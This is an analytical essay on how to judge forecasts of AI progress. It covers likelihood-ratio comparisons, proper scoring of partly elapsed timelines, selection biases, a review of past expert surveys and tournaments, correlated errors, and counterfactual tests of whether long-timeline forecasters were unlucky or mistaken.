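Judges can learn more by comparing forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired reliability, within a fixed number of events. The test uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one forecaster gave the observed outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On Comparison Of Experts*, add that the test can fail to pick the informed expert only when the two experts' forecasts are close.

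As an invented example, suppose that in 2018 three people estimated the chance that AI would reach some demanding milestone by the end of 2026. A forecaster with a long timeline said 12%, one with a short timeline said 45%, and someone confident it would not happen said 0.5%.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
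|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Long timeline | 12% | 0.77 | 0.01 | 2.12 | 0.13 |
| Confident denier | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 5.30 | 0.01 |

If AI reaches the milestone, the likelihood ratio favouring the short timeline over the long one is 45 ÷ 12, or 3.75. Suppose a judge had earlier thought 12% was three times as likely as 45% to be the right probability. Dividing by 3.75 changes the odds from 3 to 1 to 0.8 to 1, so the judge's confidence in the long-timeline forecaster falls from 75% to 44%.

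The denier does much worse. The ratio between the short timeline and the denial is 45 ÷ 0.5, or 90, so starting odds of 3 to 1 in the denier's favour become 1 to 30. The denier also does worse than the long-timeline forecaster, by a factor of 24, although both thought the milestone unlikely. One surprise therefore counts far more against a confident denial than against a late median with a reasonable chance of early arrival.

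This difference looks small under the Brier score, since 0.99 is not much worse than 0.77. It is clearer under the logarithmic score, because the gap between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards, whom Kavaler and Smorodinsky quote, treated it as an axiom that the likelihood ratio contains all the information in the data about the relative merits of two hypotheses. The logarithmic score is therefore better for comparing forecasters on a single event.

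An infinite penalty can also be too harsh, because a survey respondent may have rounded to "0%" as shorthand for "very unlikely." It is fairer to read such an answer as any probability below 0.5%, which still leaves the respondent in the denier's position.

If AI had missed the milestone, the long-timeline forecaster would have beaten the short-timeline one by a factor of only 1.6 (88% to 55%), and the judge's odds would have moved from 3:1 to 4.8:1. The denier would have beaten the long-timeline forecaster by a factor of 1.13. A forecaster who says 0.5% instead of 12% gains almost nothing if the event doesn't happen and loses a lot if it does, so saying 0.5% is worthwhile only with very strong grounds.

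A ratio of 3.75 could easily be due to luck. If 12% was the right probability, the milestone would still have happened 12% of the time, and a judge relying on the ratio would then have favoured the wrong forecaster. If 0.5% was right, the judge would make this mistake only once in 200 cases. A judge would need roughly 9 to 12 independent events of the same kind to expect a ratio of 20 between forecasters who say 12% and 45%, depending on which forecaster was right.

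The comparison also can't show that the winner was right. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts. The right figure for the milestone might have been 25%, in which case both of the more moderate forecasters were wrong by a similar amount. The ratio also doesn't depend on a forecaster's reasons, so a person who chose 45% by spinning a wheel would get the same credit as one who had studied the field.

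### Scoring a date that hasn't come

A forecast of HLMI by 2061 can be only partly scored in 2026. Someone who gives a whole timeline has in effect predicted whether HLMI will have arrived by the end of 2019, by the end of 2020, and so on. A judge can score the predictions for the years that have passed.

Taggart and colleagues justify this method for forecasts of when an event will happen, such as when a river will flood. The judge adds up the Brier scores for each date up to the present. In the logarithmic version, if the event has happened, the judge scores the probability the forecaster gave to the date it happened. If it hasn't, the judge scores the probability the forecaster gave to its not having happened yet. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this version is proper too, under standard assumptions.

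Suppose that in 2018 one forecaster gave HLMI a 1% chance of arriving in each year from 2019 onward, for a median of 2068, and another gave it a 5% chance in each year, for a median of 2028. Their total probabilities of arrival by the end of 2026 are 8% and 40%. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 92% chance and the second gave it 60%, so the outcome favors the first by a factor of 1.5. In that case, the first forecaster's probabilities of arrival by the end of each year have an average Brier score of 0.003 over the eight years, compared with 0.064 for the second. The eight scores are not independent, though, because if HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, it hadn't arrived by the end of any earlier year.

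Her lead would disappear if HLMI arrived in 2027. The second forecaster would have given that year five times the probability she did, so the overall ratio would be 5 in his favour. Anyone who had ruled out HLMI before 2100 would have the best score of all at the end of 2026, but the worst possible score if HLMI arrived the next year. On the literal question of HLMI, the score so far slightly favours long timelines, and it favours ruling out HLMI this century a little more.

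Forecasts for the years after 2026 cannot be scored yet. Two people who gave the same probabilities for every year through 2026 have identical scores today, even if one had a median of 2045 and the other 2090. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) explains more generally that even an ideal score can check a forecast only over the period in which people could have observed the event.

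Many people stated only a single date. If that date is a median, Taggart and colleagues show that a judge can still score it up to the present, but if the event hasn't happened by 2026, all medians later than 2026 get the same score. An average date can't be scored properly until the event happens, because the average depends on how far into the future the forecaster's remaining probability extends.

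#### Early arrivals enter the record first

Forecasts of events with no set date also create a bias in the record. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that events that come early can be examined long before anyone can say that the others are late. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck that area in 2019. Anyone who checks only the earthquakes that have happened will think the forecasts were too low, but the areas that stay quiet can't count in the forecasters' favour until 2038.

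In Lehmann's simulation, even a forecaster who knew every true probability seemed to underestimate how likely events were until all the deadlines had passed. He found the same effect in 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, and they were in the data because the event had already happened. Including them raised the apparent frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

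Lehmann lists technological milestones among the events that can cause this bias, so it can affect the milestones in the 2016 survey. If AI reaches a milestone in 2026 that respondents expected in 2059, their forecast immediately counts as a mistake, but a milestone they expected in 2040 can't turn out late until after 2040. A fair review has to include the milestones AI hasn't reached, and score the probability respondents gave to AI reaching each milestone by now. Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask forecasters for a probability for every year, which makes such a review possible at any time.

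### The forecaster's dilemma

People also tend to review forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, the authorities tried a group of scientists for failing to warn the public. A court convicted six of them and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became famous. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses these cases to explain that such reviews are misleading because forecasters who are checked only after a catastrophe do best by always predicting one.

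They demonstrate this by simulating 10,000 outcomes in which about a third of the variation was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but always added a large fixed amount to the forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

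The extremist was about four times worse overall but looked better in the cases people would have noticed. Proper scores don't solve the problem. Over all outcomes, the extremist's logarithmic score (lower is better) was 5.90, against 1.22 for the perfect forecaster, but on the highest 5% of outcomes the extremist scored 1.88 and the perfect forecaster 2.30. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to exaggerate. Forecasters who do so lose nothing if the extreme event doesn't happen, because nobody checks, and get great credit if it does.

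In real forecasts, people who predict dramatic change are often wrong. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. "Boomsters" assigned an average probability of 65% to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and "doomsters" assigned 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Reviewing only the outcomes that happened would have made both groups look like the best forecasters available.

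AI is also a case that people picked out after it became dramatic. People who doubted in 1970 that families would live on the Moon by 2000 were right, but their reasoning is rarely examined. Suppose ten promising technologies each have a 10% chance of taking off within a decade. A sceptic gives each one 10%, an enthusiast gives each one 90%, and exactly one takes off. On that technology alone, the sceptic's Brier score is 0.81 and the enthusiast's is 0.01, where lower is better. Over all ten, the sceptic's average is 0.09 and the enthusiast's is 0.73.

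The ratio of 3.75 in the earlier example still holds despite this. The two forecasters disagreed about AI in particular, so the milestone counts against the one who thought it less likely, regardless of how many other technologies fell short. But the selection does undermine the further conclusion that the less accurate forecaster had a bad way of making forecasts. If her 12% came from a general rule of doubting bold claims about new technology, a judge has to score that rule on all the technologies it covered. The failures of other technologies are a much weaker defence if her 12% came from an argument specific to AI.

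The same selection can happen within AI if a reviewer picks the milestones where progress has been most spectacular. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said, not by what happened. A reviewer would take every event to which researchers gave about a 10% chance, whether or not it happened, and count how many did. A reviewer who cares most about extreme outcomes can use a score that gives them more weight, but the score must be designed to remain proper. Multiplying an ordinary score by the importance of the outcome again encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

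The dilemma also depends on how predictable events are. In the simulations, when knowledgeable forecasters could predict most of the variation, the perfect forecaster beat the extremist even in the extreme cases. A critic who thinks the evidence of 2018 made fast progress easy to foresee could therefore argue that the selection hardly matters for AI. But the critic couldn't cite the success of those who predicted fast progress, because a selective review would produce such successes anyway.

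## Whether the longer record shows bad luck or a systematic error

Researchers have made many smaller predictions about AI since 2016, and a good number can now be checked. If the long timelines of 2018 came from a general habit of underestimating AI, that habit should show up in these predictions too.

### The 2016 milestones, as scored in 2023

The 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023) scored the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. The survey had asked when a leading laboratory could reach each milestone within a year of trying, so he tested the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a laboratory to do the work.

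He estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. He then recalculated the score as if the experts had given earlier or later dates for every milestone.

| Change to every date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
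| 1.5 times later | 0.26 |

In early 2023, then, the experts' dates seemed to be neither too late nor too early overall.

Levermore notes that deciding whether AI had reached a milestone was partly subjective, and his 90% range for the number reached was 7 to 15. He counted only public achievements. If the experts gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he scored their forecast as 10% for every date in between, which made them look more cautious than they were. He also warns that experts who are accurate over a few years may not be accurate over decades.

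The score is also less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Someone who started from the experts' total of nine, which was about right, and gave every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The experts did have some idea of which milestones would come first, since the score rose to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, but he tried only one shuffle.

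The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and at first came to a similar view. He counted six milestones that arrived before their even-odds date and six that were late. Only one miss fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then. If anything, his count overstates how many milestones came early. All six early ones had even-odds dates in 2026, and unreached milestones with the same date could not count as late until then. Lehmann found the same bias in forecasts of events with no set date.

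Alexander changed his mind about the experts when he looked at the next survey. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts put the same questions to a new sample of researchers, only 6% of whom had answered in 2016. By his count, nine milestones came earlier than the new respondents expected, and none came late or on time. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

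Some of those milestones had already been reached. A program beat poker champions in 2019, but the 2022 respondents predicted this for 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs by 2025, although it had done so in 2021. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so thought the question meant something harder. But that can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which they had put between four and ten years away.

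Alexander suspects that many researchers answer with a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. Whatever the current year, they put something moderately hard five to ten years off and something very hard fifty years off. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would not have moved if the experts had kept their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had just repeated the same number of years. If he is right, the good score of 2016 was partly luck, because the moderately hard tasks happened to be five to ten years away in 2016. By 2022 those tasks were only months away.

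### The milestones in December 2026

Both gradings stop in 2023, but some milestones are early or late for good, whatever AI has done since.

| Milestone | Median even-odds date | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2026 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | By 2026 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 |
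| Transcribe speech in varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | Not by June 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | Not by June 2023 |

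The median answer is 2066, while the pooled figure for the same milestone is 2059. The entry for the Putnam contest rests on the inference that systems that can solve the open problems Todd describes should have no trouble with a contest for undergraduates.

The median answers imply that about 18 of the 32 milestones should have been reached by the middle of 2026. Thirteen are accounted for: Levermore's ten, the two in mathematics, and writing a good high-school history essay, which Alexander counted as reached in 2023. The overall verdict depends on the other 19. Ten of these involve language, sound, images or data, such as translating and reading aloud, and today's systems can probably do most of them. Six are games and three need a robot. Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and code and behind them in games and robotics. Some of the games may be late only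 because no leading laboratory has worked on them, in which case they were already "feasible" in the survey's sense.

If all ten milestones have been met and no others have, the total is 23, compared with an expected 18. Even that gap is too small to prove much, because many of these milestones depend on the same advances. The errors in individual dates are much larger, and the largest are on the hardest intellectual tasks, which most resemble HLMI, such as proving publishable theorems, where the median date was wrong by forty years.

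But the same median answers gave that milestone a 10% chance by 2026, so its arrival was surprising but doesn't come close to refuting the experts' forecasts. The experts gave the Putnam milestone a 10% chance by 2031. Both milestones are in mathematics and the same kind of system reached them, so they count as little more than one surprise.

### Forecasts made since 2021

Later forecasters knew much more about AI, and most of them still underestimated it. An early example comes from two contests in which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict AI systems' scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model scored about 50%.

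A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran until October, according to its announcement of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on the subjects in question, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting politics and world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those concerned what AI could do. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

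| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not doubt all new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended existing trends.

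Mathematics has produced the largest misses. The December 2024 survey of researchers, the fourth in its series according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, gave a median date of about 2054 for solving an open problem of Millennium Prize standard, which was about 28 years too late. Later forecasters did only somewhat better. The panel of 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) put the chance that AI would solve such a problem *or substantially help to* at only 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least even odds by 2030.

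Todd gave 7% for a solution by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He also scored his other forecasts and those of several groups. He had expected AI to reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. His own formal forecasts were more mixed. Three outcomes fell inside his stated range, and the two that fell outside it were both faster than he expected.

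#### A year that forecasters mostly got right

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
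| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, too low on cybersecurity and revenue, and too high on public concern. These questions were chosen before the answers were known, so they are a fairer test than a list of famous failures. However, the forecasters were not typical. Most were recruited through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though the difference could be chance. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still have a long timeline if they think the benchmarks measure little of what HLMI requires.

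Some forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. But in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

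In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people with good records of forecasting AI's abilities got them by taking trend lines seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. Together with the success of the 2025 survey, this suggests that anyone who had a good trend line and was willing to extend it could have foreseen some of the progress. The misses since 2021 therefore can't all be explained by an event that nobody could have predicted.

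### Why ten misses may count as two

A forecaster's errors about AI are not independent. When a better training method comes along, scores in mathematics, programming and science all rise together, and everyone who failed to foresee the method underestimates all of them at once. A list of a dozen underestimates is therefore weaker evidence of a systematic error than it looks. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of ten in a row being too slow would be 1 in 1,024, but a shared cause makes such a run more likely.

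Statisticians measure this with the *effective number* of independent observations. If *n* errors vary equally and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. For ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million of them are worth no more than two.

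The chance that all ten forecasts are too slow changes just as much. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5. Each error then behaves like the difference between a number drawn for that forecast alone and a single number shared by all ten. All ten forecasts are too slow only if the shared number is the lowest of the eleven, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be lowest. An unbiased forecaster would therefore have a 1 in 11 chance of being too slow all ten times.

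The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts. If the correlation were 0.2, ten forecasts would count as 3.6 independent ones. It is probably well above 0.5 for forecasts about two mathematics benchmarks in the same year, and lower for forecasts about mathematics and robotics.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the four AI questions in the tournament favours the domain experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive if the results were independent. If the four results are worth only 1.6 independent ones, the ratio falls to roughly 5 to 1. That is still evidence that the experts understood AI better, but a judge who started with strong confidence in the superforecasters could reasonably keep some of it.

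Asking more people doesn't solve the problem either. The thousand researchers in the December 2024 survey had read the same papers and seen the same systems, so their errors were not independent. Averaging their forecasts removes the errors that individuals make on their own, but not the error they share.

### One surprise, or a failure to learn?

Forecasting specialists disagree about how to interpret this record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. He notes that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. But he also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem.

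The case for bad luck is that a single surprise may explain good forecasters' long list of misses. AI progress sped up, which affected nearly every question, so people who had reasonably thought a speed-up unlikely were wrong about nearly everything. Machine forecasters made the same mistake, which fits this explanation better than one based on human pride or wishful thinking, although the machines may have picked up human habits from their training text.

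A single surprise can excuse only the forecasts made before it. Someone who underestimates progress in 2022 can see the mistake by 2023. If they fully correct for it, their next forecast should be as likely to overestimate progress as to underestimate it. Failing to adjust after each miss is a separate error, and correlation between benchmarks can't excuse it, because the forecaster already had the earlier results.

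A careful forecaster can miss in the same direction more than once, because learning takes time. Suppose progress follows either a slow trend or a fast one, and beats expectations in 30% of years on the slow trend and 70% on the fast one. A forecaster who starts out thinking the two trends equally likely should be 70% confident in the fast trend after one year that beats expectations, 84% after two and 93% after three. One or two misses in a row are normal in this example, but by the fourth year the forecaster should be predicting fast progress.

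Todd's account of his own errors fits this pattern. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given his doubt, but the faster trend held and progress outpaced his forecasts. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

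Correcting for the last miss isn't enough if progress keeps accelerating. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress had been quicker. By March the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, up from five, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her January forecast was much too conservative.

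Other forecasters seem to have adjusted very little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year of Steinhardt's contests, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Both groups had seen the same first-year results, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The superforecasters may have assumed that the world changes slowly, a rule that serves them well on most subjects. The researchers who put the poker milestone in 2027 made a simpler mistake, since they apparently hadn't noticed what AI could already do.

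The record since 2021 therefore contains both bad luck and error. A forecaster who missed the first acceleration may have been unlucky, but one who had seen several years of underestimates and still made no allowance for another was probably making a mistake.

### Reading later misses back into 2018

None of this shows that a forecast made in 2018 was unreasonable. People who forecast in 2022 or 2025 had more evidence, so a long timeline that was well supported in 2018 could be badly supported by 2022. Alexander reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a modest version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Whether or not a drop that large was justified, forecasters were responding to evidence that nobody could have had in 2018.

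Forecasters in 2018 also lacked the trend lines that helped forecasters in 2025. The record of task lengths that Cotra used starts with models from 2019, so a critic can fault someone for ignoring that trend in 2025 but not in 2018.

The surveys also reached mostly different people, as only 45 of the 740 researchers who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Even within one group, accuracy on short-term questions may reveal little about accuracy on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions that have been settled and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. That finding is about risks rather than timelines, but it does not support dismissing a person's views about the distant future because they scored poorly on benchmark questions.

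The score of 0.21 on the 2016 milestones also doesn't vindicate the 2061 median for HLMI, because it mostly measures how well people forecast the next few years.

Later misses can still reveal a bad method that people were already using in 2018. If researchers in 2022 gave whatever number of years sounded right for a hard problem, their predecessors may have done the same, and a date chosen that way has little evidence behind it in any year. Critics can look for this habit directly in the 2016 answers, where changing the wording of the question moved the median by 77 years. But a person can use a bad method and still choose a date close to what the evidence supported, so showing that the date itself was unreasonable requires the evidence that existed in 2018.

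## What would show that a forecaster was unlucky rather than unreasonable

A forecaster is *unlucky* if the evidence supported the forecast but made what then happened improbable. Both conditions are necessary. Someone who picks a date for AGI arbitrarily is not unlucky in this sense, even if an unlikely discovery makes AGI arrive sooner, because the evidence never supported the forecast.

A forecaster can be unlucky in two ways. Something improbable can happen after the forecast, as when a fair die lands on six, or the evidence available at the time can happen to be misleading about a fact that already holds. If Jervis is right, the analysts who judged Iraq's weapons in 2002 were unlucky in the second way. The AI researchers of 2018 could have been unlucky in either way. Fast progress might have depended on later events that could easily have gone differently, or AGI might already have been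 closer than anything published in 2018 suggested.

### Could progress easily have been slower?

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) explains and criticises these criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks of a counterfactual |
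|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow |
| Logical consistency | The principles that link the change to its result must fit with one another and with the change |
| Historical consistency | Rewrite as few well-established facts as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | The linking principles must agree with well-established theory |
| Statistical consistency | They must also agree with well-established statistical patterns |
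| Projectability | They must have testable implications that hold up elsewhere |

Logical consistency is the hardest of these to apply. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railroads the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early should also predict railroads. Virmajoki thinks this standard is too strict. To learn what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100, we imagine that the driver slowed down and keep the laws of physics the same. In the same way, we can remove one event from history and keep our theories about everything else.

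#### No Transformer in 2017

The Transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. It processes a whole passage of text in parallel instead of word by word, so it makes good use of large numbers of chips. Most leading language models since then have used it.

Suppose the Transformer's inventors had spent 2017 on another project. That is a small change to history, but it would have slowed AI down for long only if nobody else had found anything comparable, which seems unlikely. The Transformer's main ingredient, attention, lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter to one another, and it had been used in machine translation since 2014. By 2018 other groups were also getting good results by training older designs on large amounts of text. A delay of a few years is plausible, but a delay of decades would require a much larger change to history, in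 which many competing groups failed for decades.

A critic of long timelines who says that somebody else would have found the idea within a year faces Elster's objection that, if it was so easy to find, its absence in 2017 in the imagined history is hard to explain. Virmajoki's answer works here too, since the critic can imagine that one team chose a different project and leave every other team as it was. The critic still needs evidence that AI ideas usually have several independent discoverers. If the history of the field showed that most major advances had a near-simultaneous rival, that would support the claim that somebody else would have found the idea soon. Virmajoki warns that such tests rarely settle anything in history, because the generalisations need extra assumptions before they predict anything and conditions change from one period to the next.

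A counterfactual without the Transformer also needs an assumption about investment. The Transformer sped up progress directly, by getting more out of each chip, and probably also indirectly, by producing results that attracted investors. If investors would have put just as much money into other designs, its absence would have delayed progress less than if they had stayed away.

The main difficulty in defending the 2018 forecasts as unlucky is that the Transformer paper had been published in 2017. The Transformer could be part of the bad luck of people who answered the 2016 survey, because it surprised them, but a researcher who gave a forecast in 2018 could have read the paper. It was still uncertain then how much the design would achieve.

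#### No rise in spending on training

Most of the increase in spending on training AI systems came after 2018, which makes it a better candidate for bad luck. To work out what would have happened without that increase, we have to specify why spending stayed lower. Virmajoki illustrates this by asking what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have had bread, but if he had not gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. Similarly, a recession that frightened investors would have left AI as promising as before, with less money behind it. But if companies had held back because larger systems disappointed them, the technology itself would have been different, and we could learn little from that case about the effect of money.

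Figures from Epoch AI, reported in Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), allow a rough estimate of how long AI would have been delayed by a recession that kept computation at its 2018 level. Between 2020 and 2025, the computation available for training a leading system grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and better methods made each unit of it about 3.0 times as useful each year. Together, these raised effective computation by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Assuming those rates held from 2018 to 2026, better methods alone would have taken about 17 years to produce the same progress, and AI would have reached its present abilities around 2035.

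Methods might have improved more slowly, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. At half the pace, the same progress would have taken about 35 years, until 2053. Both dates are somewhat too late, since even a fixed budget would have bought more computing as chips became cheaper. Still, the range runs from a modest delay to roughly what the surveys expected. The length of the delay depends on how much the money sped up the improvement in methods, which nobody has established.

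If one company had refused to spend, several of its rivals could have afforded to go ahead. Only something that stopped all of them, such as a long financial crisis or a shortage of chips, would have kept spending flat.

Even if such a crisis could easily have happened, the forecasters were unlucky only if the rise in spending was improbable on the evidence of the time. Someone who bets against six on a die loaded to land on six four times in five has made a bad bet, even though the die could easily land on another number. By 2020 the rise did not seem improbable to at least one careful observer. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, looked at past growth and planned data centres and more or less predicted the building boom that followed. Others remained sceptical for longer. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only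 about $100 million. Someone who expected slow growth in spending in 2018 would therefore still have had respectable forecasters on their side four years later, but those forecasters were ignoring a trend.

#### Close calls as an excuse

A *close-call counterfactual* is the claim that events nearly went another way. Tetlock found that experts whose political forecasts had failed were especially likely to make this claim. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for instance, argued that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly saved it.

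A forecaster's claim to have been nearly right may be true even if it is convenient. But if people with failed forecasts would say this whatever the facts, their saying so is very weak evidence, and a judge needs some other reason to believe it.

The best evidence that a forecaster was unlucky is a written record from before the outcome. A researcher who said in 2018 that her late date assumed flat spending had identified what her forecast depended on, while one who first mentions spending in 2026 may be looking for an excuse. If she claims that AI nearly stalled, she should also say for how long, because a two-year delay in inventing the Transformer would not explain a forecast that missed by forty years. Her claim is more credible if she applies the same standard to her successes and is willing to admit that some technology she rightly doubted nearly took off. It is also more credible when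 it comes from someone whose own forecast looks less impressive as a result, such as a forecaster with a short timeline who concedes that a lucky funding boom made her look good.

### Tracing a failed forecast to its error

When forecasters write down their reasoning instead of just answering a survey, a reader can find the step that failed and ask whether the evidence supported it. Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors), is probably the most explicit published argument for a mid-century date, though it came two years after the forecasts at issue and concerned transformative AI rather than AGI.

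Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains Cotra's method for forecasting when transformative AI will become possible. She first estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a similarly powerful neural network with 2020 methods, which was an enormous amount. Better methods would reduce that amount each year, while cheaper chips, a growing economy and a greater willingness to spend would increase how much computation somebody could afford. Transformative AI becomes possible when somebody can afford the amount required.

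Nobody knew the required amount, so Cotra used several guesses, which she called anchors. One was based on what a brain does, and another on all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution. She divided 90% of her confidence among the anchors and, as Epoch AI notes, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The median date was in the 2050s.

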